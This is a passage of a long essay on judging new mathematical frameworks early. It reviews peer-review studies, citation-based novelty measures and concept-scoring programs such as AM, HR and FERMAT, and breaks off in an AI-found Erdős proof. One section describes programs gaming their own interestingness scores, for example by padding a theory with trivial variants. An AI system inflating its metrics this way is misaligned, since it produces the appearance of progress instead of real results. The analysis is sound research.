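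Some specialists raised doubts early. According to Rosser, Guckenheimer (1973) stressed the problem with using time as a control. The paper appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* a year before Zeeman published his stock-market model and four years before Sussmann and Zahler's first attack.

None of this was a good reason to stop work on the social applications. In 1983 Johnson and Lacher recommended that the US Navy fund this work for three to five years, but only if applicants named their variables, argued that the model was plausible, explained how they would measure what it required, and collected data or ran experiments. They advised that research on how organizations work, the Navy office's reason for wanting the theory, should wait until those projects had shown whether the theory was useful in the social sciences at all.

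## What experiments show about human reviewers of novel work

The histories of Maxwell, Grassmann, category theory and catastrophe theory show several ways an early judgement can go wrong, but not how often it does. Estimating that requires a large set of works that people judged before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers have assembled such sets from journal submissions, grant proposals and citation records, although none of these measures unifying power directly.

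### Why famous cases give no error rate

Stories of neglected ideas that later succeeded don't show how often early readers are wrong, because people forget the good ideas that nobody revived. Suppose that early readers dismissed 1,000 frameworks, and that historians know of five that somebody revived. The readers could have been wrong one time in 200, if those five were the only good ones, or half the time, if 500 were good and the other 495 disappeared.

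Some of the stories are also exaggerated. The Slate Star Codex post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whom colleagues supposedly ridiculed before events proved them right, and found that the claims did not hold up very well. Most false alarms, by contrast, never become famous. Catastrophe theory became a famous one only because it had been fashionable first.

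### Manuscripts that medical journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted only 62. Including those, 808 were eventually published, and the researchers counted their citations.

By this measure the journals generally judged well. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and manuscripts that reviewers scored low received fewer than those they scored high. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

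An editor can be right about nearly every rejection and still miss every outstanding paper. The journals rejected all 14 of the most successful papers, but those 14 made up less than 2 per cent of the roughly 750 rejected manuscripts that later appeared elsewhere, so the journals' record looks better when measured across all of those rejections.

The result is also not very surprising. If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random from the 808, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. Editors desk-rejected about 77 per cent of all manuscripts, so desk-rejecting 12 of these 14 was not far from the usual rate. The journals should have done better than chance, since their judgements predicted citations across the whole sample, and a paper in *The Lancet* gets extra attention whatever its merits. Still, 14 papers are too few to show that editors are worse at recognizing outstanding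 work than ordinary good work. Some of the rejections may also have been sensible, because a good paper can suit a specialist journal better.

A study of ecology journals, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, found a similar overall pattern. Rejected manuscripts later received, on average, about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them.

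Desk decisions matter because they are so common. The University of Vermont reports that editors at *Science* rejected about 80 per cent of submissions before review over five years. These decisions are also fairly inconsistent. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes a test in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly. The disagreements came from loosely defined criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

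### Evaluators assigned at random

A serious weakness of journal records is that editors choose the reviewers, so a harsh score may reflect either the paper or the reviewer. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, addressed this problem by assigning proposals to evaluators at random in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease and recruited 142 evaluators from the faculty, only some of whom worked on the disease. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

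The choice of evaluator strongly affected a proposal's score. Differences between proposals accounted for 26 per cent of the variation, and differences between evaluators for 19 per cent.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. To measure closeness, the researchers compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. Scores were about one point higher for the most distant pairings than for the closest. Because the pairings were random, this is good evidence that expertise caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. If so, when a framework claims to cover many fields, specialists in each field may be hardest on the part they know best.

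The researchers ranked proposals by novelty, measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. With other features of the proposals held constant, the most novel scored 2.67 points below the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores.

This second finding is much weaker than the first. Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so the researchers had to adjust for its topic, its length, its author's record and other features. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the scores. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is not statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjusted figure is better because adding more controls made the estimate more negative. But a proposal's novelty is the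 same for every reviewer, and at about 14 scores per proposal, the 689 scores cover only about 50 proposals. This is a small sample for separating the effect of novelty from other effects.

Even if the penalty for novelty were firmly established, it would not show how often reviewers were wrong, because the experiment did not track how the research turned out. The researchers acknowledge that very novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

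### Novelty in finished papers

The largest study of journal decisions found no penalty for novelty. For *Is Novel Research Worth Doing*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021) obtained confidential review records from two publishers. The records covered more than 20,500 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and nearly 7,000 submitted to physics journals, according to Gaskell's *Study Finds No Publishing Bias Against Novel Research*. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted than less novel ones, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about both. At the top journal, reviewers neither favoured nor penalized novelty, while editors strongly favoured it.

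The summary in the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) reports that reviewers did not disagree more about novel work than about other work. Greater disagreement would lead to rejection wherever acceptance requires consensus. The summary adds that the journals favoured novel work that was well situated in the existing literature.

The two studies may be compatible. A reviewer of a finished paper can see whether the unusual idea produced a result, while a reviewer of a proposal has to guess. Authors who expect a journal to dismiss their work may also never submit it. Someone judging a new framework is usually in the proposal reviewer's position, because the definitions are complete but most of the applications do not exist. The less encouraging study is therefore probably more relevant, although its evidence on novelty is more limited.

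*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) examines how people with expertise in one or several domains weigh novelty against feasibility. In a field experiment with a NASA competition, 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for an arm for a small robot called Astrobee. A robotic arm suits such research better than a framework does, because engineers can build it and find out fairly soon whether it works.

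### Unusual combinations of references

The study of medical journals followed its manuscripts for about a decade. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked 15 years of citations to 661,643 papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together.

Some new pairs are more surprising than others, so the researchers weighted each pair by how little the two journals had in common. For each journal, they listed how often papers in the previous three years had cited it alongside every other journal. In a small example with three other journals, the lists might be (3, 0, 5) and (6, 2, 3). The cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they share nothing, is

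(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) ≈ 0.81.

The pair therefore adds only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to the paper's novelty. A pair with no common companions would add 1.

By this measure, 89 per cent of the papers had no novelty. The researchers called a paper highly novel if it ranked in the top 1 per cent of its field for novelty. After 15 years, the odds that a highly novel paper was among the 1 per cent most cited were 57 per cent higher than for a comparable paper with no new pairs. If the comparable paper had a 1 per cent chance of reaching that group, the highly novel one would still have a chance of only about 1.6 per cent. Highly novel papers were also more likely to end up among the least cited.

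In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Most of this gain came from citations in other fields. In their own field, they were less likely to be among the most cited for the first seven years and never gained a significant lead. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) than expected. A committee that relied on two years of citations from specialists would therefore tend to undervalue them.

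The researchers illustrate their measure with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph brain tissue layer by layer. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in the paper's reference list were new, and each linked a materials science journal with a biology journal. The paper did not enter the top 1 per cent in biology until 2012.

The measure counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years, which a judge working in 2001 could not have known. This rule excluded trivial combinations, but it may also have removed some of the ideas that nobody wanted. Wang and colleagues found their main results robust to this choice. However, Teplitskiy and colleagues found little connection between the novelty of submissions and their later citations, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

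### Papers that slept for decades

Fifteen years would have been too short to judge Grassmann's work. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched a century of publications, including 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, for papers that received few citations for a long time and then suddenly many.

Earlier researchers had chosen arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B. Let cₜ be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let its best year be year m. Draw a straight line from its first-year count to its count in year m, and call the height of the line ℓₜ. Then add up the yearly shortfalls:

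B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t from 0 to m.

A paper whose citations grow steadily has no shortfall, so B is 0. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then receives ten in year 10, the line rises by one a year and B is 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. If it goes uncited for 50 years and then receives 100 citations in year 50, B is 2,450.

The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so very long delays in recognition are the extreme end of something common. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that highly novel papers owe their extra success to other fields rather than their own.

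*A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists copy references more or less at random, and citations to some simulated papers still rise after ten years of neglect. So a late rise in citations does not prove that early readers missed something. But chance seems unable to produce the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, the highest score for delayed recognition was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data.

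The study cannot show how often readers miss valuable work, because it left out papers with no citations, about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. Most of those papers are probably unimportant, but any valuable idea that is still unrecognized could well be among them. Few citations also don't necessarily mean that readers dismissed a paper. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete counts as a sleeping beauty, although Niels Bohr published a reply to it the same year.

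### What citations and combinations leave out

The highest scorers found by Ke and colleagues also show why late citation is a poor measure of unifying power.

| Paper | Published | Awakened | B | What it provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummers and Offeman | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 | A recipe for graphitic oxide |
| Patterson | 1939 | 2004 | 5,923 | A formula for particle size from X-rays |
| Pearson | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 | The basis of principal component analysis |
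| Wiener | 1938 | 2001 | 1,215 | A way to expand random quantities in series |

Pearson's method summarizes many measurements with a few combinations of them, and researchers in many fields now use it. It is much closer to a framework than the recipe is, yet the recipe scores almost three times as high. People began to cite the recipe when they needed the material. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were likewise oriented towards applications.

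Citations can also greatly understate how much a framework unifies, because people have less reason to cite its source as it becomes part of ordinary practice. For example, hardly anyone who uses linear independence cites Grassmann, because the idea is standard textbook material.

New combinations of references are a flawed measure for a different reason, because they show that an author drew on distant subjects, not that one strict pattern of reasoning accounts for both. A paper that cited dairy science and planetary astronomy in support of Tappenden's joke theory of milkshakes and Saturn would score very well. The measure would also miss a pattern that unifies two areas whose journals people already cite together.

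Other indicators don't solve this problem. Shibayama (2026) lists several, including the first appearance of a word, rare combinations of keywords, and the distance between a paper and its neighbours when software represents texts as points in space. He cautions that novelty remains elusive and that disciplines may value different kinds of it. A framework can be new by all of these measures and still only repackage known results.

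### Credit for definitions

Reviewers also respond to what their profession rewards. The mathematician David Bessis describes this from experience in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He writes that his most innovative preprint introduced a new kind of category, and that its real contribution was a pair of definitions. Once he had those right, the main theorem took only a few pages. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, partly because hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries remained to be written.

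In another paper, he then used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. Each reflection in such a group fixes a flat subspace of a complex space, called its mirror. The conjecture is that removing all the mirrors leaves a space in which every sphere of dimension two or more can shrink to a point. The solution permanently raised his standing. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

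While working out the details of the definition, he unexpectedly found that his construction was essentially equivalent to one that other mathematicians had developed in algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. This was early evidence that the concept was more than a device for a single proof. The evidence did not depend on solving the conjecture, and a reader who knew both fields could have noticed it.

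Bessis thinks mathematicians follow an unwritten code under which definitions earn no credit and the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems. If he is right, referees have little reason to spend weeks finding out whether a new definition is general, and authors have little reason to write one up. But his story is one person's recollection, and it is subject to selection bias, because the definition became known by solving a famous problem. A mathematics professor commented on the essay that the mathematicians they knew, including some very good ones, did not seem to follow such a code.

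People can check a proof, and a solution to a hard conjecture used to be good evidence that its author had found a worthwhile new concept. Bessis argues that AI breaks this link, because a system can prove a theorem without producing concepts that anyone else can use.

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, wants to reward concepts directly. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting the human contribution that remains, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts or organizing a theory. The same subtraction would apply to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the writing. Guo holds that definitions and methods may be worth more than the solution of a given problem, and that the best framework can make a problem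 disappear.

The main objection to giving credit for concepts is that it is harder to audit than credit for theorems. Bessis, who would like concepts to be valued more, acknowledges that they lack the objective test that proofs have, and that rewarding theorems made careers less arbitrary and helped mathematicians guard against nepotism. Two referees who disagree about a proof can go through it line by line until one of them finds a gap or concedes, but they may have to wait twenty years to learn whether a definition is fruitful, and the better-connected author may win in the meantime.

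Guo's subtraction also makes the credit depend on the date. A definition that no standard tool could produce in August 2026 might be easy for one to produce a few months later. Its human credit would then fall, even though it unified as much as before. A framework proposed entirely by an AI would earn no human credit, however general it was. The scheme may be a fair way to compare mathematicians, but they cannot use it to choose which framework to work on.

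## Programs that invent mathematical concepts and score them

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that invent mathematical concepts and calculate a score for how promising each one is. Human reviewers rarely state exactly what they reward, but these programs turn early judgement into a formula, so we can work out which concepts it favours and which it would overlook.

### AM's ratings

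The best-known early program was AM, which Lenat (1976) described in a doctoral thesis of the same name. Lenat gave it 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and worth. Most slots were empty at first, and AM filled them in one at a time. Some heuristics also created new concepts.

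One of AM's heuristics applied to operations that turn one kind of thing into another. If an operation gave an unusual result for some items, AM grouped those items into a new concept. For example, one operation lists a number's divisors. A set with only two members is unusually small, so AM created a concept for numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

Another of AM's heuristics loosened conditions that were rarely satisfied. In Lenat's illustration, only 2 of 244 random pairs of lists are equal. AM therefore searched for weaker versions of equality and found "has the same length as", from which it developed the whole numbers.

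AM ranked its possible tasks by the formula

priority = R × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C).

A, F and C are ratings of the action, the slot and the concept. R combines the ratings of the reasons for doing the task. AM took the square root of the sum of their squares, divided it by 1,000 and capped the result at 1. Suppose the task of checking the examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. Then R is √420,000 / 1,000, or about 0.648. If A is 100, F is 700 and C is 800, the bracket comes to 630 and the priority to about 408.

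Lenat made up this formula as a first guess and kept it because it worked. His experiments suggest that the exact values mattered little. When he gave every starting concept the same worth, AM made largely the same discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long. Removing the concept of equality did far more damage, because AM then never discovered numbers. Most of the judgement seems to have come from the heuristics and the choice of starting concepts.

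AM arrived at multiplication by four routes, including repeated addition and an operation that pairs the members of two sets. When the results agreed, AM gave multiplication a high worth. This is the closest it came to rewarding unification, since the agreement connected operations that had been separate.

AM also clearly missed the value of at least one concept. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties, and dropped it. Lenat lists exponentiation among the key concepts that AM never mastered, which stopped its progress in number theory.

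Lenat saw the difficulty in having AM rate each concept before developing it, since a concept's worth is often clear only in hindsight. He wrote that heuristics, too, are often "merely compiled hindsight". One way to find them was to work backwards from known discoveries, which he illustrated with the heuristic that produces the primes. AM's performance declined as it moved away from its starting concepts, as one would expect if its rules came from discoveries close to those concepts.

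Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance, which makes it hard to say how much of the success belonged to the program. Lenat's thesis shows that the success depended partly on how he interpreted the output. AM's own label for the primes was "Divisors-of-Inverse-of-Doubleton". It recorded the theorem that every number has a unique prime factorization as an entry stating that the operation "prime factorings" is a function, meaning that it gives one answer for each number. Only someone who already knew the theorem would see it in that entry, so Lenat could not have recognized a concept that was new to mathematics in the same way.

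### HR's measures, worked by hand

HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh presented in 2000, builds concepts with a small set of general rules and rates them with simple scores. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, give formulas for five of the scores:

- Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of values in each example of the concept. "n is prime" gets 1, and "a divides b" gets 1/2.
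- Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept.
- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept.
- Novelty depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples.
- Productivity is the share of the theory's entries that the program built using the concept.

Suppose a program starts with equality, multiplication and the numbers from 1 to 10. It can define squares in two steps, by setting the two factors in a × b = n equal to each other and then checking whether any such factor exists. Defining primes takes three steps, which are using multiplication to define "a divides n", counting the divisors of n, and requiring the count to be 2. The program can also produce the trivial concept "n equals n" in one step, by setting the two sides of an equality to be the same number.

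| Concept | Parsimony | Applicability | Comprehensibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n equals n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| n is a square | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| n is prime | 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.73 |

The empty concept wins easily. Applicability rewards a concept for excluding as little as possible, which is the opposite of Kitcher's demand for stringency.

Scoring concepts for novelty can also work against unification. The numbers from 1 to 10 with an odd number of divisors are 1, 4 and 9, which are also the squares. The two concepts have the same examples, so neither counts as fully novel. The match continues beyond 10 because divisors come in pairs, such as 2 and 6 for 12, except when a divisor times itself equals the number. A program could propose this equivalence as a theorem connecting the two concepts, but the match would lower their novelty scores.

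Productivity comes closest to measuring fruitfulness, but it is zero for every new concept, because the program has not yet built anything with it.

### Evolving a score in FERMAT

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the scoring formula instead of choosing one themselves. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. The theory is a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links from each entry to the ones the program made from it.

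At each step the program can apply one of nine rules for making definitions or four for making conjectures, or try to prove or disprove a conjecture. For number theory it sends the conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover. One definition rule repeats an operation, which turns "add one" into addition, addition into multiplication, and multiplication into powers. Other definition rules fix a variable, negate a condition, or count the cases that satisfy a condition. The conjecture rules propose, for example, that one condition implies another or that nothing satisfies a given condition.

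The program earns one point whenever it produces an item on a list. For number theory, Tsoukalas and colleagues listed 180 concepts and statements from an introductory textbook. They made a similar list of 67 items for a finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual.

Points are rare, so the program needs some guide to which concepts to develop next. That guide is a short Python program that takes a concept and the current theory and returns an interest score. The search for a good one runs as follows:

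1. The language model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes new ones.
2. FERMAT runs each new program 16 times and counts the points it earns.
3. The results determine which programs the model sees in later rounds. Four populations evolve separately, to keep the programs varied.
4. Every eighth round, the model also picks out useful pieces of the best programs and stores them in a library for later use.

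The search lasts 64 rounds. Without the fourth step, it is essentially FunSearch, an older method. The table shows the average number of listed items found in a one-minute run, from three starting points.

| Score | Zero, "add one" and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
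| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best program | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved without the library | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Evolved with the library | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly helped. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found more than twice as many items with the evolved scores as with the best of the others. The library gave the better average from only one of the three starting points, and the gain of about 1.6 items was small next to the standard deviation of 10.5 across the four runs behind that average. Tsoukalas and colleagues suspect that the library's stored pieces speed up the early rounds but later make the model's programs too alike.

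HR's novelty score did no better than random choice overall. The formula in the paper gives the share of concepts that have the same examples as the one being scored, so less novel concepts get higher scores. This may explain the result if HR used the formula as written.

The best average is only about 13 per cent of the 180 items. The program found powers and primes from basic arithmetic, but by the time it reached primes, the theory had usually grown so large that it rarely did anything useful with them. In the finite field, it defined the sum of three copies of an element but did not conjecture that this sum is always zero.

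The list also limits what we can learn from the experiment about early judgement. A concept earns a point only if it is already in a textbook, so a completely new concept would earn nothing, however general it was. The program loses time but no points on useless concepts, so the point count directly measures misses but not false alarms. A better test would evolve a score on number theory and then use it, unchanged, in the finite field.

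### Efficiency and compression

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) ask how an AI exploring mathematics, which they compare to a probe sent to another planet, could identify what is worth reporting back. Most of what it could report is true but pointless. For example, if every pair of statements in a set of ten true ones is joined with "and", and the same is done with the results each time, the number of statements grows to 100 after one round, 10,000 after two and 10¹⁶ after four, ignoring small factors.

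They first propose measuring a theorem's efficiency, the total length of the statements in its shortest proof divided by the length of the theorem. An efficient theorem is short, but quoting it saves a lot of work. A theorem of length 10 whose shortest proof has length 2,000 scores 200.

A score that rewards short statements with long proofs favours some useless theorems. A sentence giving the millionth digit of π is short, and proving it takes a very long calculation, but hardly any other proof would use it. One variant that Barkeshli and colleagues discuss avoids this problem by measuring both the statement and the proof by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a text. A short program can produce the whole calculation for π, so the theorem no longer scores highly. However, no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

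For concepts, Barkeshli and colleagues point to a score from earlier work on program libraries, which measures how much a new definition compresses what we already have:

score = cost of the old library − cost of the definition − cost of the rewritten library.

Suppose a library of proofs is 500 symbols long, and a 12-symbol pattern occurs in it ten times. Defining a name for the pattern takes 14 symbols, and each use of the name takes 2. Replacing the pattern with its name shortens the library to 400 symbols, so the score is 500 − 14 − 400 = 86. If the pattern occurs only once, the rewritten library is 490 symbols long and the score is −4.

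The compression score handles one case better than Kitcher's criteria do. Roland's version of a science puts "God willed that" before every premise, and Kitcher's criteria rate it as highly as the original. Its compression score would be negative, because the additions make every derivation longer.

Compression does seem to be a feature of human mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues measured it in the main library of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library's longest proof took about 600 lines, but would have taken about 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in the language's most basic terms. Most of the saving comes from definitions built on other definitions.

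Some newer systems use scores of this kind. DreamCoder and Lilo look for repeated patterns in the computer programs they write and turn them into named functions. Minimo rates conjectures by difficulty and favors those its prover can barely prove, but it cannot invent definitions. Graffiti3, from January 2026, proposes inequalities about networks and then searches for networks that violate them. Barkeshli and colleagues informally compared several systems by having three language models grade them on ten criteria for a discovery agent. FERMAT scored highest, but the graders often disagreed. On whether Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions, one answered yes, one no and one partly.

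Barkeshli and colleagues say that how to reward a system for creating abstractions is an open research problem, and they don't claim to have found the right formula.

### Concepts that change a search

The mathematician Asvin G. thinks compression leaves out what matters most about a concept, which is how many new questions it opens (*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, 2026). The essay defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search landscape, the tree of all possible moves in trying to solve a problem.

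An implicit concept, such as a chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous, changes which moves one tries first. An explicit concept adds a new move. For example, people wondered whether they could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. Seven bridges can come in 5,040 orders, and the failure of one order shows almost nothing about the rest. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces had an odd number, so there was no such walk. Counting the bridges at each piece of land was a new move, and it settles every puzzle of this kind.

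The definition is broad enough to include even a superstition that makes a chess player avoid good moves, because that also reshapes the search. Asvin G. therefore judges a concept by how much information it yields for a given amount of effort, where information means a change in how strongly one believes a conjecture. For example, a calculation that raises confidence in a conjecture from 50 to 95 per cent multiplies the odds by 19.

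The essay lists five things that make a concept good. It should replace many steps of reasoning with one, help with a family of problems, and break hard problems into parts that can be checked separately. It should also raise new questions and reveal structure that different fields share. Euler's idea eventually did all of these. It led to the concept of a graph, a set of points joined by edges. If a connected graph drawn on a sphere divides the surface into simple patches, the number of points minus the number of edges plus the number of patches is always 2. On a surface with g holes (a doughnut has one), the same calculation gives 2 − 2g, so one can learn about the shape of a surface by counting.

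A judge could have checked the first of these qualities immediately, by comparing one count with thousands of attempted walks, and the second with a few more bridge puzzles. But the link with the shapes of surfaces came from questions that nobody could ask until the concept existed. A compression score would have done even worse at the start, because there were hardly any proofs about bridges for the concept to shorten.

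Asvin G. gives no formula for any of the five. The list describes a valuable concept better than HR's measures do, but no program could use it as it stands.

### Value in another domain

Parsimony, applicability and comprehensibility depend only on a concept's definition and examples, so they cannot measure its use in any domain. FERMAT's points come from a list that covers only one subject. AM could have raised a concept's worth if the concept proved useful in another subject, but only after AM had worked on that subject.

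The compression score is more promising. Suppose the pattern from the example above occurs once in each of 30 subjects. A program that processes the subjects separately gets a score of −4 every time and rejects the definition. A program that processes them together saves 10 symbols 30 times and uses 14 for the definition, so the score is 286. The concept is the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes only from the choice of library.

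A program that scores concepts by how much separate proof they replace could recognize some general concepts on the day they appeared. When Kan introduced adjoint functors in 1958, the separate proofs they could replace were already in the literature, and a program that covered enough of it could have detected the reduction.

There are two obstacles. First, the program has to find the same pattern in both subjects. Quarter turns of a square combine like remainders on division by 4, since three quarter turns followed by two more have the same effect as one. But if a library describes the turns with diagrams and the remainders with arithmetic, the two descriptions share no text to compress. Someone first has to describe both in the same terms, which is often the hard part of inventing the concept. Second, Barkeshli and colleagues guess that the time to find a pattern grows exponentially with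 its size. If each extra symbol doubles the work, a pattern of 40 symbols takes about a billion times as long to find as one of 10.

Second, the score covers only proofs that already exist. Under such a score, Maxwell's equations might have earned credit for connecting light with electricity, but they would have earned none for radio, which came later.

Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest looking for bottlenecks, which are results that many proofs use to get from one field to another. Their example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem. This measures links between fields more directly than compression does, but like compression, it works only after somebody has proved results in both fields.

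### Programs that optimize their own scores

A program that chooses its work by a score tends to produce whatever the score overrates. The best programs that Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved gave too much weight to equality, which is useful at the start, and so filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. The programs that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt often rewarded concepts with long construction histories and many links. They gave high scores to irrelevant early concepts, and the search then built more on those. Lenat had to rate finding examples above finding special cases, because otherwise AM could keep specializing a concept until nothing satisfied it.

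Scores that count how often a concept is used are also easy to inflate. Suppose a program used a concept to build 3 of a theory's 20 entries. The concept's productivity is 3/20, or 0.15. If the program adds 80 trivial variations on that concept, productivity rises to 83/100, although nobody has learned anything. Compression has the same weakness if the library includes the program's own output, because the program can write the same argument 50 times and then raise its score by shortening it.

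The natural safeguard is to calculate the score on material the program did not write. FERMAT partly does this, because evolution selects scoring programs by points from the textbook list, regardless of how interesting they rate their own concepts. The drawback is that the list contains only old concepts.

Barkeshli and colleagues mention an experiment that could avoid this by training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. One could test a score in the same way, by giving it the algebra and topology of 1957 and seeing where it ranks Kan's definition of adjoint functors among a few hundred others from the late 1950s that proved useless. Any useless definitions it ranked highly would be false alarms. The score's designers would have to finish it before choosing the date, because they already know how adjoint functors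 turned out, just as Lenat knew about primes.

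## Two AI-found methods that mathematicians carried further

In spring 2026, AI systems solved two open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people soon used the methods from both proofs on other problems. Specialists commented on each proof while it was new, so we can compare what they expected with what had happened by December.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Each member a has the weight 1/(a log a), where log is the natural logarithm. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum of the weights is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier bound on this sum, by Jared Lichtman of Stanford University, was about 1.399.

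The usual way to prove such bounds uses probability and goes back to a paper Erdős published in 1935. Each member a of the set is assigned the chance that a random whole number equals a times a number with no prime factor smaller than a's largest prime factor. For 6, this means 6 times an odd number, and the chance is 1/12. For 10 and 15, the multiplier can't be divisible by 2 or 3, and the chances are 1/30 and 1/45. If the set is primitive, no number can have two of these forms, so the chances add up to at most 1. For large a, the weight is at most about 1.78 times the chance, which gives a bound of about 1.78. Lichtman's refinements lowered it to 1.399.

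That route can't bring the bound down to 1, because it uses only the property that no number takes two of these forms. Some sets that are not primitive also have this property, and their weights can add up to about 1.78. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) points this out with hindsight, although Lichtman had already published the observation behind it.

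In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to the language model GPT-5.4 Pro. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by rephrasing it in terms of probability, while the model worked directly with whole numbers. Its proof relied on the von Mangoldt function Λ(q), which is log p if q is a positive power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ over the divisors of n gives log n. For n = 12, Λ is nonzero only at the divisors 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

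Alexeev and colleagues turned this into a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. From n, the chain moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and it continues until it reaches 1. From 12, for example, it moves to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each, or to 4 with probability 0.44.

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Let every number n pass an amount 1/(n log n) down to its divisors, in the proportions above.
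2. What n receives from its multiples almost exactly equals what it passes on.
3. The total that crosses from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is 1, plus an error of order 1/log x.
4. No part of the flow goes through two members of a primitive set, because one would then divide the other. The members' weights therefore add up to at most 1, plus an error of the same order.

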